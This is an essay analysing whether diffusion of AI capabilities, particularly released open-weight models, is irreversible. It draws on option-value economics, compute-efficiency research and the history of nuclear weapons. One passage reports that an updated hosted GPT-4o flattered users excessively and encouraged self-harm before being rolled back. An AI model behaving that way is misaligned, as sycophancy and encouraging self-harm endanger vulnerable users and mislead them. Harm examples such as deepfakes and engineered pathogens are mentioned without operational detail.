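# How permanent is the spread of AI capabilities?

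## What it means to say that an AI capability cannot be taken back

An AI capability diffuses when it spreads from the organisation that first had it to other people and organisations, who can then use it or build it themselves. Many people in AI policy believe that once a capability has diffused, nobody can withdraw it, whatever they later learn about its dangers, and that the people who release it therefore decide for everyone who comes afterwards.

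The dispute is mostly about models that developers publish for anyone to download. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Where we are right now on open source*, found it terrifying that one company could "unilaterally make this decision for all of humanity". But in July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting such releases, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The AI company Anthropic did not sign, but said that it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". That reservation matters more if a mistaken release is permanent.

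### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. In training, an algorithm runs the network through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The weights give the trained model its capabilities, and they can be stored in a file.

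Training a model and running it afterwards, which is called inference, both need compute (chips and processing time), but in very different amounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

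Someone who obtains the finished weights skips nearly all of that. They pay for inference and, if they want to change the model's behavior, for fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training on new examples. Most of the worry about permanence comes from the fact that a model is very expensive to make but almost free to copy.

### Three ways a capability spreads

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and alter. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, that most releases leave out the training data and much of the code. Without those, people who download a model can use and modify it but cannot remake it from scratch. According to Astral Codex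 Ten, they can use a model "but not improve upon it", at least not beyond the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date), because that takes compute they don't have. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with 2016, when OpenAI planned to be open and critics assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms, so that a leak would turn anyone into a frontier lab.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers and lets users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then change the model, restrict it or switch it off for everybody at once.

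Capabilities also spread through methods, when researchers publish how they trained a model and others repeat it. A cheaper form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading ones. Distillation can't advance the frontier, since it needs a teacher that is already there, but it can spread existing frontier capabilities. It also works on hosted models, because it needs only their outputs. Someone who stole the weights of a hosted model would have roughly what a person who downloads an open-weight model has, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

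An owner who shuts off a model therefore ends access only to that model. If competitors have already distilled it or worked out how to train one like it, the capability remains available elsewhere. Much loose talk about permanence comes from confusing what happens to a model with what happens to a capability.

### The irreversibility premise

The irreversibility premise is the claim that nobody can withdraw a capability once it has diffused. Its best-known statements are about model weights rather than capabilities. Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled," because nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". They acknowledge that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people find models, can take one down, and that this is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions. Motivated people can still get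 the file if somebody has stored it or posted it elsewhere.

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", since people can copy and redistribute the weights "freely and indefinitely". They also make the stronger claim that released models "cannot be recalled or contained". Containment means limiting what people do with the copies, and a society might manage some of that without getting any copies back.

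Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, for which no such rollback was possible. Like the safety report, they concede that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it. But nobody has a reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies that already exist.

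The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the premise in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial), some are grey, and perhaps one is black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." This claim is about knowledge, so it is much broader than a claim about files. Bostrom argues that if a simple recipe for a nuclear bomb had existed, a ruined civilisation would remember it or find it again as soon as physics research resumed.

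Hardly anything is irreversible in principle, so "cannot be taken back" needs a practical standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes a workable one, under which a change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it, given the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. The release of a model's weights very probably meets this standard. A determined government could remove the model from the large public sites, but it could not find every copy on private disks, especially abroad. The paper adds that a technology can also become irreversible when people come to depend on it in daily life. Hosted models could become permanent in this way, even though their owners are able to switch them off.

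### From the premise to the foreclosure claim

The irreversibility premise by itself is only a statement about what people can undo. The conclusion that usually follows it is about what later people lose, and it can be called the foreclosure claim. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
2. So the capability stays available.
3. So the capability stays consequential: it goes on making a real difference to what people can do, for good or harm.
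4. So later people cannot choose to be without it.

People who make this argument tend to concentrate on step 1, which is the easiest to establish. Each "so" adds a new claim, and every step needs its own evidence.

Step 2, on availability, does not follow from step 1, on recall. A person who has a model file still needs hardware that can run it, software that can load it and enough skill to use them together, and any of these might be scarce. Step 2 could also be true for reasons unrelated to step 1. If a hundred laboratories know how to train an equivalent model, the capability would remain available even after somebody had destroyed every copy of the original.

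The inference from availability to consequence is even weaker. Computer viruses written for the home machines of 1990 survive in archives, where a curious person can find them. Nobody has recalled them, but they threaten almost no one because the machines they attacked are gone. In this case steps 1 and 2 hold, but step 3 is false. Bostrom denies that we can un-invent, but his position is more conditional than that slogan suggests and allows for such cases. He describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one way for a vulnerability to close is for protective technology to make it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. The world becomes permanently vulnerable only if no protection is possible and technology does not regress.

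Step 4 is ambiguous about whose choice is lost. An individual can decline to use an AI model but can't decline to live among others who use it. The foreclosure claim is that people can no longer make that second choice collectively. The claim also needs a time frame, because "later people" could mean next year's voters or their great-grandchildren, and a capability that next year's voters can't escape could be obsolete by the time their great-grandchildren are alive.

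### Why losing the choice would matter

Even if all four steps hold, somebody still has to explain why it is wrong to leave later people with fewer choices, since every generation does that to some degree. The fullest answer comes from environmental law. In her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*, the American international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed a principle called conservation of options. In *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources*, Weiss (1993) restates it as a requirement that each generation conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that it "does not unduly restrict the options available to future generations". Weiss (2008) defends the principle in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* by arguing that we cannot predict what later generations will value, so we have to leave them the means to satisfy their own values.

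Weiss's principle of conserving options is appealing for AI because people in 2060 may have good reasons, which nobody can guess now, for wanting a world without some capability. She wrote about rivers, species and climate, though, so applying it to inventions is an analogy. The principle is also milder than it first sounds. In the longer statement in United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, she rejects the idea that conserving options means preserving the status quo. She counts new technology as a way of adding options, and her test is whether diversity survives on balance. She accepts covering farmland with solar panels, for example, even though this rules out crops there for as long as the panels stand, because the panels may save scarcer fuels. Where a dam or a mine would destroy something unique, she asks for extreme caution, if the project goes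 ahead at all.

A released model is more like the solar panels if its capability fades in importance within a few years, and more like the drowned valley if the capability stays dangerous indefinitely. The moral weight of step 4 therefore depends on step 3. Economists can put a price on the difference, which they call option value.

The principle can also count against holding models back, because a released model gives people options they would otherwise lack. Astral Codex Ten grants that open weights could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated economy as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Appealing to the choices of later people therefore doesn't settle by itself whether to release a model.

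### Two kinds of harm

Whether an old capability stays consequential depends heavily on the harm in question, and one distinction does most of the work.

Some harms, called fixed-capability harms, do not diminish as a released model ages, because they require only a certain level of ability. For example, a teenager who wants to make a fake nude picture of a classmate needs only an image model that can produce a convincing one. Once he has that model on his computer, the existence of better models elsewhere does not reduce the harm he can do. The photograph he starts from is no harder to alter than before, and the classmate has no better model that would protect her.

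Other harms, called relative-advantage harms, require an ability better than what defenders or rivals have. For example, a criminal might use an AI model to search an online shop's software for a flaw that will let him in. If the shop has already run a stronger model over the same software and repaired what it found, the criminal's model may turn up nothing of use. His model is as capable as when he downloaded it, but the target has changed. Researchers call the relative strength of attackers and defenders in a field the offence-defence balance. Bengio and colleagues judge it uncertain which side will gain more from AI in cyberattacks.

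Relative-advantage harms and fixed-capability harms are not always easy to separate. The shop's exposure depends on its own defences, not the best on the market, and a small business that never updates its software can stay exposed to an old model for years. For such a victim, a relative-advantage harm behaves much like a fixed-capability one. Fixed thresholds can also shift. If companies that sell synthetic DNA start screening their orders, advice on making a pathogen becomes less useful to an attacker, who then needs a way around the screening too.

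For fixed-capability harms, steps 1 and 2 are nearly enough to support the foreclosure claim, unless somebody builds a defence that raises the threshold. For relative-advantage harms, the claim also requires evidence that old models keep an advantage over the people they might be used against, which is much harder to show.

### The evidence that bears on each step

Several separate bodies of evidence bear on the argument, and most of them speak to only one or two of its steps.

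| Kind of evidence | Step it tests | What would count against the foreclosure claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of irreversible choices | 4: later people cannot choose to be without the capability | The lost choice is worth little if the capability soon fades |
| Historical cases of technologies lost or given up | 2: the capability stays available | Societies have lost, or stopped using, technologies that they once had |
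| Studies of how people copy know-how | 2: the capability stays available | Files and written methods are of little use without contact with skilled people |
| Records of released models | 1, 2 and 3: recall, availability and consequence | Withdrawal makes models hard to obtain, or people stop using them |
| Benchmark measurements of how fast models fall behind | 3: the capability stays consequential, for relative-advantage harms | Released models lose their edge quickly |
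| Measurements of what models cost to run and rebuild | 2: the capability stays available | Use depends on scarce chips that few people control |
| Studies of defences | 3: the capability stays consequential, for both kinds of harm | Protection overtakes old capabilities and reaches the people who need it |

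## Theory: how much choice is lost when a capability fades

Economists began studying irreversible choices in the 1970s, mostly choices about land. If engineers leave a valley alone this year, they can still flood it next year, but once they flood it, they cannot get the old valley back. Leaving it alone therefore has a value beyond what people earn from the valley in the meantime. The same reasoning can put a value on what later people lose in step 4 of the foreclosure argument, the choice to live without an AI capability.

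### The price of an act that cannot be undone

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict the project. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts usually replaced an unknown future benefit with its average. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

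They go wrong because an average leaves out the decision that people will make once they know more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out with a planner who can develop a piece of land now or leave it wild. Next period the planner will learn what the land is worth in each condition. If she has already developed it, she has to take the developed value, whatever that turns out to be. If she has left it wild, she can look at both values and pick the higher one. Her option value is what she expects to gain by choosing after she learns instead of before:

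option value = E[max(developed, wild)] − max(E[developed], E[wild])

Here E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Option value can't be negative, because a planner who waits can always make the choice she would have made anyway. But Fisher points out that it is zero unless the planner will learn something and will still be free to act on it.

In the case of AI, the wild land corresponds to a capability that somebody can still withdraw. Suppose nobody knows yet whether the world will be better off with a certain capability, but people will find out later. Its continued availability is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to them. If they can withdraw it, they will keep it in the good case and get 10, and withdraw it in the bad case and get 0, so on average they expect 5. If they can't withdraw it, they get either 10 or −10, so on average they expect 0. Irreversibility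 therefore lowers the expected value by 5.

Now suppose that four fifths of the effect has faded by the time they find out, so the stakes are only +2 or −2. Their expected payoff is 1 if they can withdraw the capability and 0 if they can't, so irreversibility lowers it by only 1.

This version of the example assumes that benefits and harms fade together, which they need not do.

| What has faded | Good case | Bad case | Expected value if people can withdraw it | Expected value if they can't | Cost of irreversibility |
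|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | −10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Benefits and harms | +2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefits only | +2 | −10 | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| Harms only | +10 | −2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In every row, the loss from irreversibility is the probability of the bad case multiplied by its size, because people would only withdraw the capability in the bad case. The loss is therefore the same whether or not the benefits fade. An old image generator may belong in the "benefits only" row. Artists and advertisers have moved on to better ones, but the old one is still good enough for a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate. Falling use of a model doesn't show that the loss from its irreversibility has disappeared.

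Irreversibility also comes in degrees. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of farmland turned back into forest, which may look like the original forest but has a different ecology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) account for this by multiplying the expected loss from a disaster by the probability that users cannot switch back to the old technology. If that probability were one fifth, the figure in the first row of the table would fall from 5 to 1. For published weights the probability is close to one, so nearly all of any reduction has to come from the capability fading.

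Option value is easy to overrate. The OECD chapter describes research on Costa Rica's tropical forests in which option value favoured more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same could easily be true of AI. If the chance of the good case in the example rises from 50% to 90%, the expected value of an irreversible release rises from 0 to 8, while the loss from irreversibility falls only from 5 to 1. A developer who badly misjudges the odds therefore makes a bigger mistake than one who forgets about option value.

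### When people learn only by using the technology

Fisher's planner learns by waiting, and so does the society in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best policy in their model is therefore to adopt the technology gradually and speed up once people are fairly confident that it is safe. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms may appear only when the technology is used. In his model, the chance of noticing a harm rises with the extent of adoption, so a society can't learn about harms by waiting without adopting the technology.

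For example, suppose that a technology's damage, if it is real, will be three times its benefit, and that people care equally about two periods. Under Gans's assumptions, if they can reverse adoption, they should adopt the technology fully as long as the chance of damage is below 50%. At 40%, they should expect a loss in the first period, but learning whether the damage is real is worth that loss because they will stop if it is. If they can't reverse adoption, they should adopt fully only up to a 20% chance of damage. Above that, they should adopt partially, or not at all if the chance is high enough.

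In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, the scale of the technology can only go up, so holding back now preserves the option to halt later. They recommend that regulators cap how fast a company may scale up and adjust the cap as evidence comes in.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where a government that delays controls to learn more avoids committing money it can't recover, but warming continues in the meantime. Similarly, if regulators hold back a medical AI model while they study it, patients it could have saved may die.

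Still, Gans's argument supports offering hosted access early much more strongly than publishing weights early. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can learn from millions of users and still switch the model off. Publishing the weights gives up the ability to switch it off, and makes sense as a way of learning only if outside researchers can learn things from the weights that they could not learn from the hosted version.

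### How an old model loses its advantage

How fast a capability fades depends on what other people can do in the meantime. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a formula for what a developer gets for its money:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The developer spends an amount i on training. The function fₕ, hardware price performance, converts those dollars into a number of computations. The function fₐ, algorithmic efficiency, converts the computations into performance p, a directly measurable quantity such as the model's accuracy on a test. Chips get cheaper and researchers find better training methods, so both functions rise over time, and the same i buys a higher p every year.

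This has two effects. The access effect is that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers, including the richest, get more performance from any given budget.

A made-up example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one point of performance, and that a dollar buys ten times as much effective compute each period as in the last. A lab spends $100 million on each model it trains, a company spends $1 million and an individual spends $10,000. Capability X appears at 9 points. The lab reaches 9 points in period 1 and publishes the weights.

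| Period | Lab's newest model | Company's newest model | Individual's newest model | The published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The company can train its own model with capability X in period 3 and the individual can in period 5, so the capability becomes more widely available. Meanwhile, the published model falls from level with the best in the world to four points behind the lab and two behind the company. The formula therefore predicts both that a capability will spread and that any fixed model will lose its relative advantage, but people who argue about open weights often mention only one of these effects.

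Pilz and colleagues discuss ways the real world differs from the example. Leading developers raise their spending every year and keep their best methods secret, which moves the frontier away from an old model even faster. But people can download or steal models that they could never have afforded to train.

A performance ceiling matters more, because it limits how far an old model can fall behind. Suppose that performance above 10 makes no practical difference for some task. The lab reaches the ceiling in period 2, the company in period 4 and the individual in period 6. From then on, the published model, at 9, is one point behind all of them and never falls further behind. A model that is already at the ceiling never falls behind. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so newer ones hardly improve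 on them. Old models therefore fade fastest at tasks where more ability is always useful, and may not fade at tasks where a moderate amount is enough.

Diminishing returns can have a similar effect. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. It measures performance by loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. With the paper's preferred numbers, the leader's advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the advantage starts to shrink after about ten years.

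But the meek developer trains a new model every year, while a published model file stays as it is. Under the same equations, the file's distance from the frontier keeps growing, though more and more slowly, towards a limit, because even the best possible model has some error left. Gundlach and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that capabilities will spread, but not that any particular old model will catch up.

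Their conclusion also depends on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers and two others, proves that if a measure has an upper bound, as an exam score does, the gap between rich and meek developers must eventually close. If the measure has no upper bound, the gap will last forever unless performance rises extraordinarily slowly with compute.

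Two models can look almost equal when measured by their accuracy on each step of a task, but very unequal when measured by the length of task they can finish. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of finishing one of about 693. Somebody who only needs ten-step tasks would barely notice the difference, but somebody who needs 500-step tasks would find that the weaker model almost always fails.

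### Which harms fade

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed capability. This distinction helps identify which harms an ageing model can still do. Frontier policies deal with the most capable models at a given time, whatever they can do. For example, a government may want to know how close the leading labs are to human-level AI. Fixed-capability policies deal with a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Governments can hope to track the frontier, because reaching it takes enormous computing clusters. They have much less chance of restricting a fixed capability, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

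Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which engineers need less and less uranium to build a nuclear weapon. At first inspectors would watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology hasn't developed like that, but she writes that AI which needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years.

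Toner's distinction, which is about what a policy aims at, complements the distinction between relative-advantage and fixed-capability harms, which is about how a harm works. The performance effect reduces relative-advantage harms, such as attacks on an online shop's software, if the shop uses the newer models to defend itself. The access effect can also reduce these harms by making such defences cheap enough for small shops. But neither effect directly reduces fixed-capability harms, and the access effect makes them worse by letting more people cause them.

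Chess illustrates both kinds of fading. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now run a program that beats the world champion. Such a program loses to the newest chess engines, so it has faded against machines, but it hasn't faded against people because they haven't got much better. We therefore have little reason to expect a harm to fade just because AI improves if that harm depends on getting past a human being or a human body.

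Toner considers the objection that the frontier matters even for fixed capabilities, because defenders can use the best models against anything weaker. For example, a vaccine developed with a frontier model might protect people from a virus designed with an older one. She thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, and includes it in her proposal to use the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" for preparing defences. Pilz and colleagues are doubtful about biology in particular. They suggest that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents made with a weaker one.

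A capability can also fade for some parts of a crime but not others. Fogelson and colleagues treat the ability to automate a phishing campaign as a possible threshold, since further improvement may add little once a model can do it reliably. But there may be no upper limit on how many people a criminal can attack or how quickly he can adapt to their defences. An old model could then still send convincing emails, but fewer and fewer of them would get past the latest filters.

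### If others would have got there anyway

In the example of the lab, the company and the individual, the individual could have trained a model with capability X in period 5 even if the lab had never published anything. The lab's release let him have one in period 1, four periods earlier, so the lab is responsible only for what happened in those four periods that would not have happened otherwise. On this view, a release determines when later people start living with the capability, but not whether they do.

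The premise is plausible for most capabilities. Pilz and colleagues argue that even if the leading developers recognised that a model was uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, rising efficiency would keep spreading the ability to build one. Toner supports limited restrictions on access because they delay the wide availability of a capability. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that where a capability has a ceiling, export controls on chips delay a rival but do not stop it permanently.

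An option has value only if using it would change what happens. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should invest in AI, points out that a real option requires a credible right to act and a meaningful decision to make later. In the earlier example with stakes of +10 and −10, if there is an 80% chance that other developers will have spread an equivalent model by the time people learn the truth, withdrawing the first model helps in only the other 20% of cases. The loss from irreversibility then falls from 5 to 1.

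That is the same reduction as when four fifths of the effect had faded, but it is much less comforting, because fading makes later people safer. Here the capability may be as harmful as ever, and only one developer's share of the blame has changed.

The counterfactual argument also becomes less convincing when every developer uses it. Suppose five labs could each publish a model with capability X, and each reasons that the other four will publish anyway. Each may be right that its own restraint would achieve nothing, but together they remove a choice they could have preserved by agreement. The argument is therefore a fairly good defence of a single developer but a poor answer to the foreclosure claim, which is about diffusion as a whole.

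It also assumes that a release doesn't change when later capabilities become available. Suppose that a new level of capability normally becomes freely available every 12 months. If one release brings one level forward by six months and changes nothing else, its effect on availability ends on the original date. But suppose that each release shortens the wait for the next by 10%, because other developers copy its methods, train on its outputs or feel pressure to respond. The fifth level then arrives after about 49 months instead of 60, which is 11 months early, and the tenth after about 78 months instead of 120, which is 42 months early.

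Even if only the dates have moved, that can change the outcome when something else is happening on its own schedule. If a defence against the tenth level takes 90 months to build and distribute, it is ready two and a half years early in the slow sequence and a year late in the fast one. People could die in that year who would have been protected in the slow sequence, even though the capability arrives in both.

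It is uncertain how strongly releases speed each other up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that AI models good enough to improve chips and algorithms would make efficiency rise even faster. They expect this to favour the leading developers, who can run the most and the best of these automated researchers, and it would happen whether or not anyone published weights. They also describe growing secrecy, which slows the spread of methods. OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

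A model that is already behind the frontier when it is released probably speeds up other followers more than it speeds up the leaders. If so, compounding mainly shortens the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. That leaves less time to prepare defences, but it is a smaller effect than speeding up AI progress as a whole.

### Permanent effects of a temporary capability

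Old models become obsolete, but the best reply to the fading argument is that a capability can matter for only a few years and still change the world permanently.

A capability can fade and still limit later choices, most simply by causing a single irreversible harm. If somebody uses an AI model to make a contagious virus, the virus will not become less contagious when a better model comes out. Toner accepts that one AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.

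Fading reduces this risk by limiting how long people are exposed to it. Suppose a capability brings a 1% chance of catastrophe in its first year. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 50 years is about 40%. If the risk halves every year, the chance is only about 2%, however long one waits. Many people would still refuse to accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a somewhat earlier release. And for fixed-capability harms, which are the most likely to be catastrophic, the risk may not halve.

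In Gans's model, people discover a harm by suffering it, so his case for learning by using the technology does not help here. He has in mind harms from which a society can recover and learn, such as job losses and misinformation. The power to withdraw the model would help only if somebody used it before the attack, perhaps after a failed attempt or a worrying test. The danger of a single catastrophe is therefore a reason to be careful about giving access at all, including hosted access, and only partly a reason to worry about irreversibility.

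A capability can also last through later models. Developers fine-tune a released model for new purposes or train other models on its outputs, and these models may stay in use long after people stop using the original. How much the original release matters depends on what the developers would have done without it. If they could have started from another model of similar quality, the release made little difference to how long the capability lasts.

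The more worrying possibility is that an old model becomes more capable even though its file stays the same, contrary to what the discussion of fixed models above assumed. Toner warns that somebody may find techniques that suddenly make already released models much better at hacking. Users can also give an old model more compute when they run it. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that inference can substitute for training, so that a model with half the training compute can perform as well if its user doubles the inference compute. This becomes more affordable as chips get cheaper.

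This has limits. Fogelson and colleagues note that extra inference has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on long tasks. Techniques that improve old models will usually improve new ones too, so the old ones will not regain their relative advantage. However, fixed-capability harms depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with newer ones. A model that was safely below some dangerous threshold at release could cross it three years later, and by then nobody could take it back. A developer that tests a model before publishing its weights learns only what people can do with it using the techniques available at the time.

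Finally, institutions may come to depend on a capability. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm students' learning. By then teachers may have rewritten their courses around them, and no school will want to be the only one to give them up. Pilz and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which a company builds its AI model into products that people already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software. Customers may then stay with it even when competitors' models are just as good, because switching is too much trouble.

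People can come to depend on hosted models too, so they can lose the choice to live without a capability even when step 1 of the foreclosure argument is false.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the harm grows as the technology improves, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. They conclude that, when the possible damage is large, society should usually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, since a short delay is a small loss compared with being stuck with something that gets more harmful every year. A school that replaces its chatbot with a better one each September does not depend on any particular model, so it is no freer to stop using chatbots when last year's model becomes obsolete.

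## Historical cases: what it has taken to lose or give up a technology

One assumption of the theory of irreversible choices, and step 2 of the foreclosure argument, is that a capability nobody withdraws will still exist later. History contains exceptions. People have forgotten how to make things they once made, and at least one government has dismantled nuclear weapons it had built in secret.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, then "in an important (though qualified) sense" they would have uninvented them. They disagreed with a group of prominent American defence scholars who had compared the discovery of the atomic bomb to that of fire and concluded, "The atomic fire cannot be extinguished."

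### Knowledge that dies with the people who have it

The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words, diagrams or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. The fuller version of the argument, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), uses the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride one can't describe how they do it, so they teach children by running along beside them.

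Explicit knowledge that has been widely copied will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge is more fragile. It passes from person to person, decays when people stop practising, and dies out if nobody new learns it. So if building a nuclear weapon takes a lot of tacit knowledge, and all design and production stopped for about two generations, the tacit part might vanish. People could still have every diagram and textbook, but they would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than simply copy the old weapons.

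A technology that has been uninvented in this sense can therefore be reinvented later. Archaeologists have taught themselves to chip flint tools, a skill that had long died out in industrial societies, though they can't be sure they do it the way their ancestors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that relearning a tacit skill may be as slow and difficult as learning it the first time.

The claim that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge needs evidence. A physicist might reasonably expect that they don't, as many physicists did in 1943.

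### What each country had to learn again

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its first recruits heard five lectures that already contained the basic idea of an atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, had advised Edward Teller not to bother joining because he thought the only hard part would be producing the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

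Most of them worked on problems that had looked like details. The army and navy had no gun that could fire one piece of uranium into another fast enough, so Los Alamos had to design one. In 1944 the scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons to work in a gun, so they turned to implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium from every side at once. They had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set them off almost simultaneously, which nobody had needed to do so precisely before.

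The Soviet Union had very good instructions for building an atomic bomb, but still found it hard to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, and Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided to copy it. The team still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton later said that his scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

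Besides information, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission. Some of them later wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. But none of them had worked on everything. They knew some tricks for handling plutonium, but not how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape. Early plans for Britain's atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them on weapons.

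| Country | Approximate start | First test | Help with weapon design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known contact with earlier designers |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes on implosion |

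The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because a country could have been slow for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. All five countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more people and money than designing the bomb. Britain's programme had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a useful comparison because it had access to American stocks of nuclear material and to the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first explosion was too weak to destroy the test tower. However, Livermore had deliberately tried an unusual material instead of copying what worked. The other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against the strongest version of their view.

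The practical mishaps are more convincing. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had all the materials they needed for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of the centrifuges destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and a drop of sweat was enough to unbalance a machine spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. They solved the problem by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

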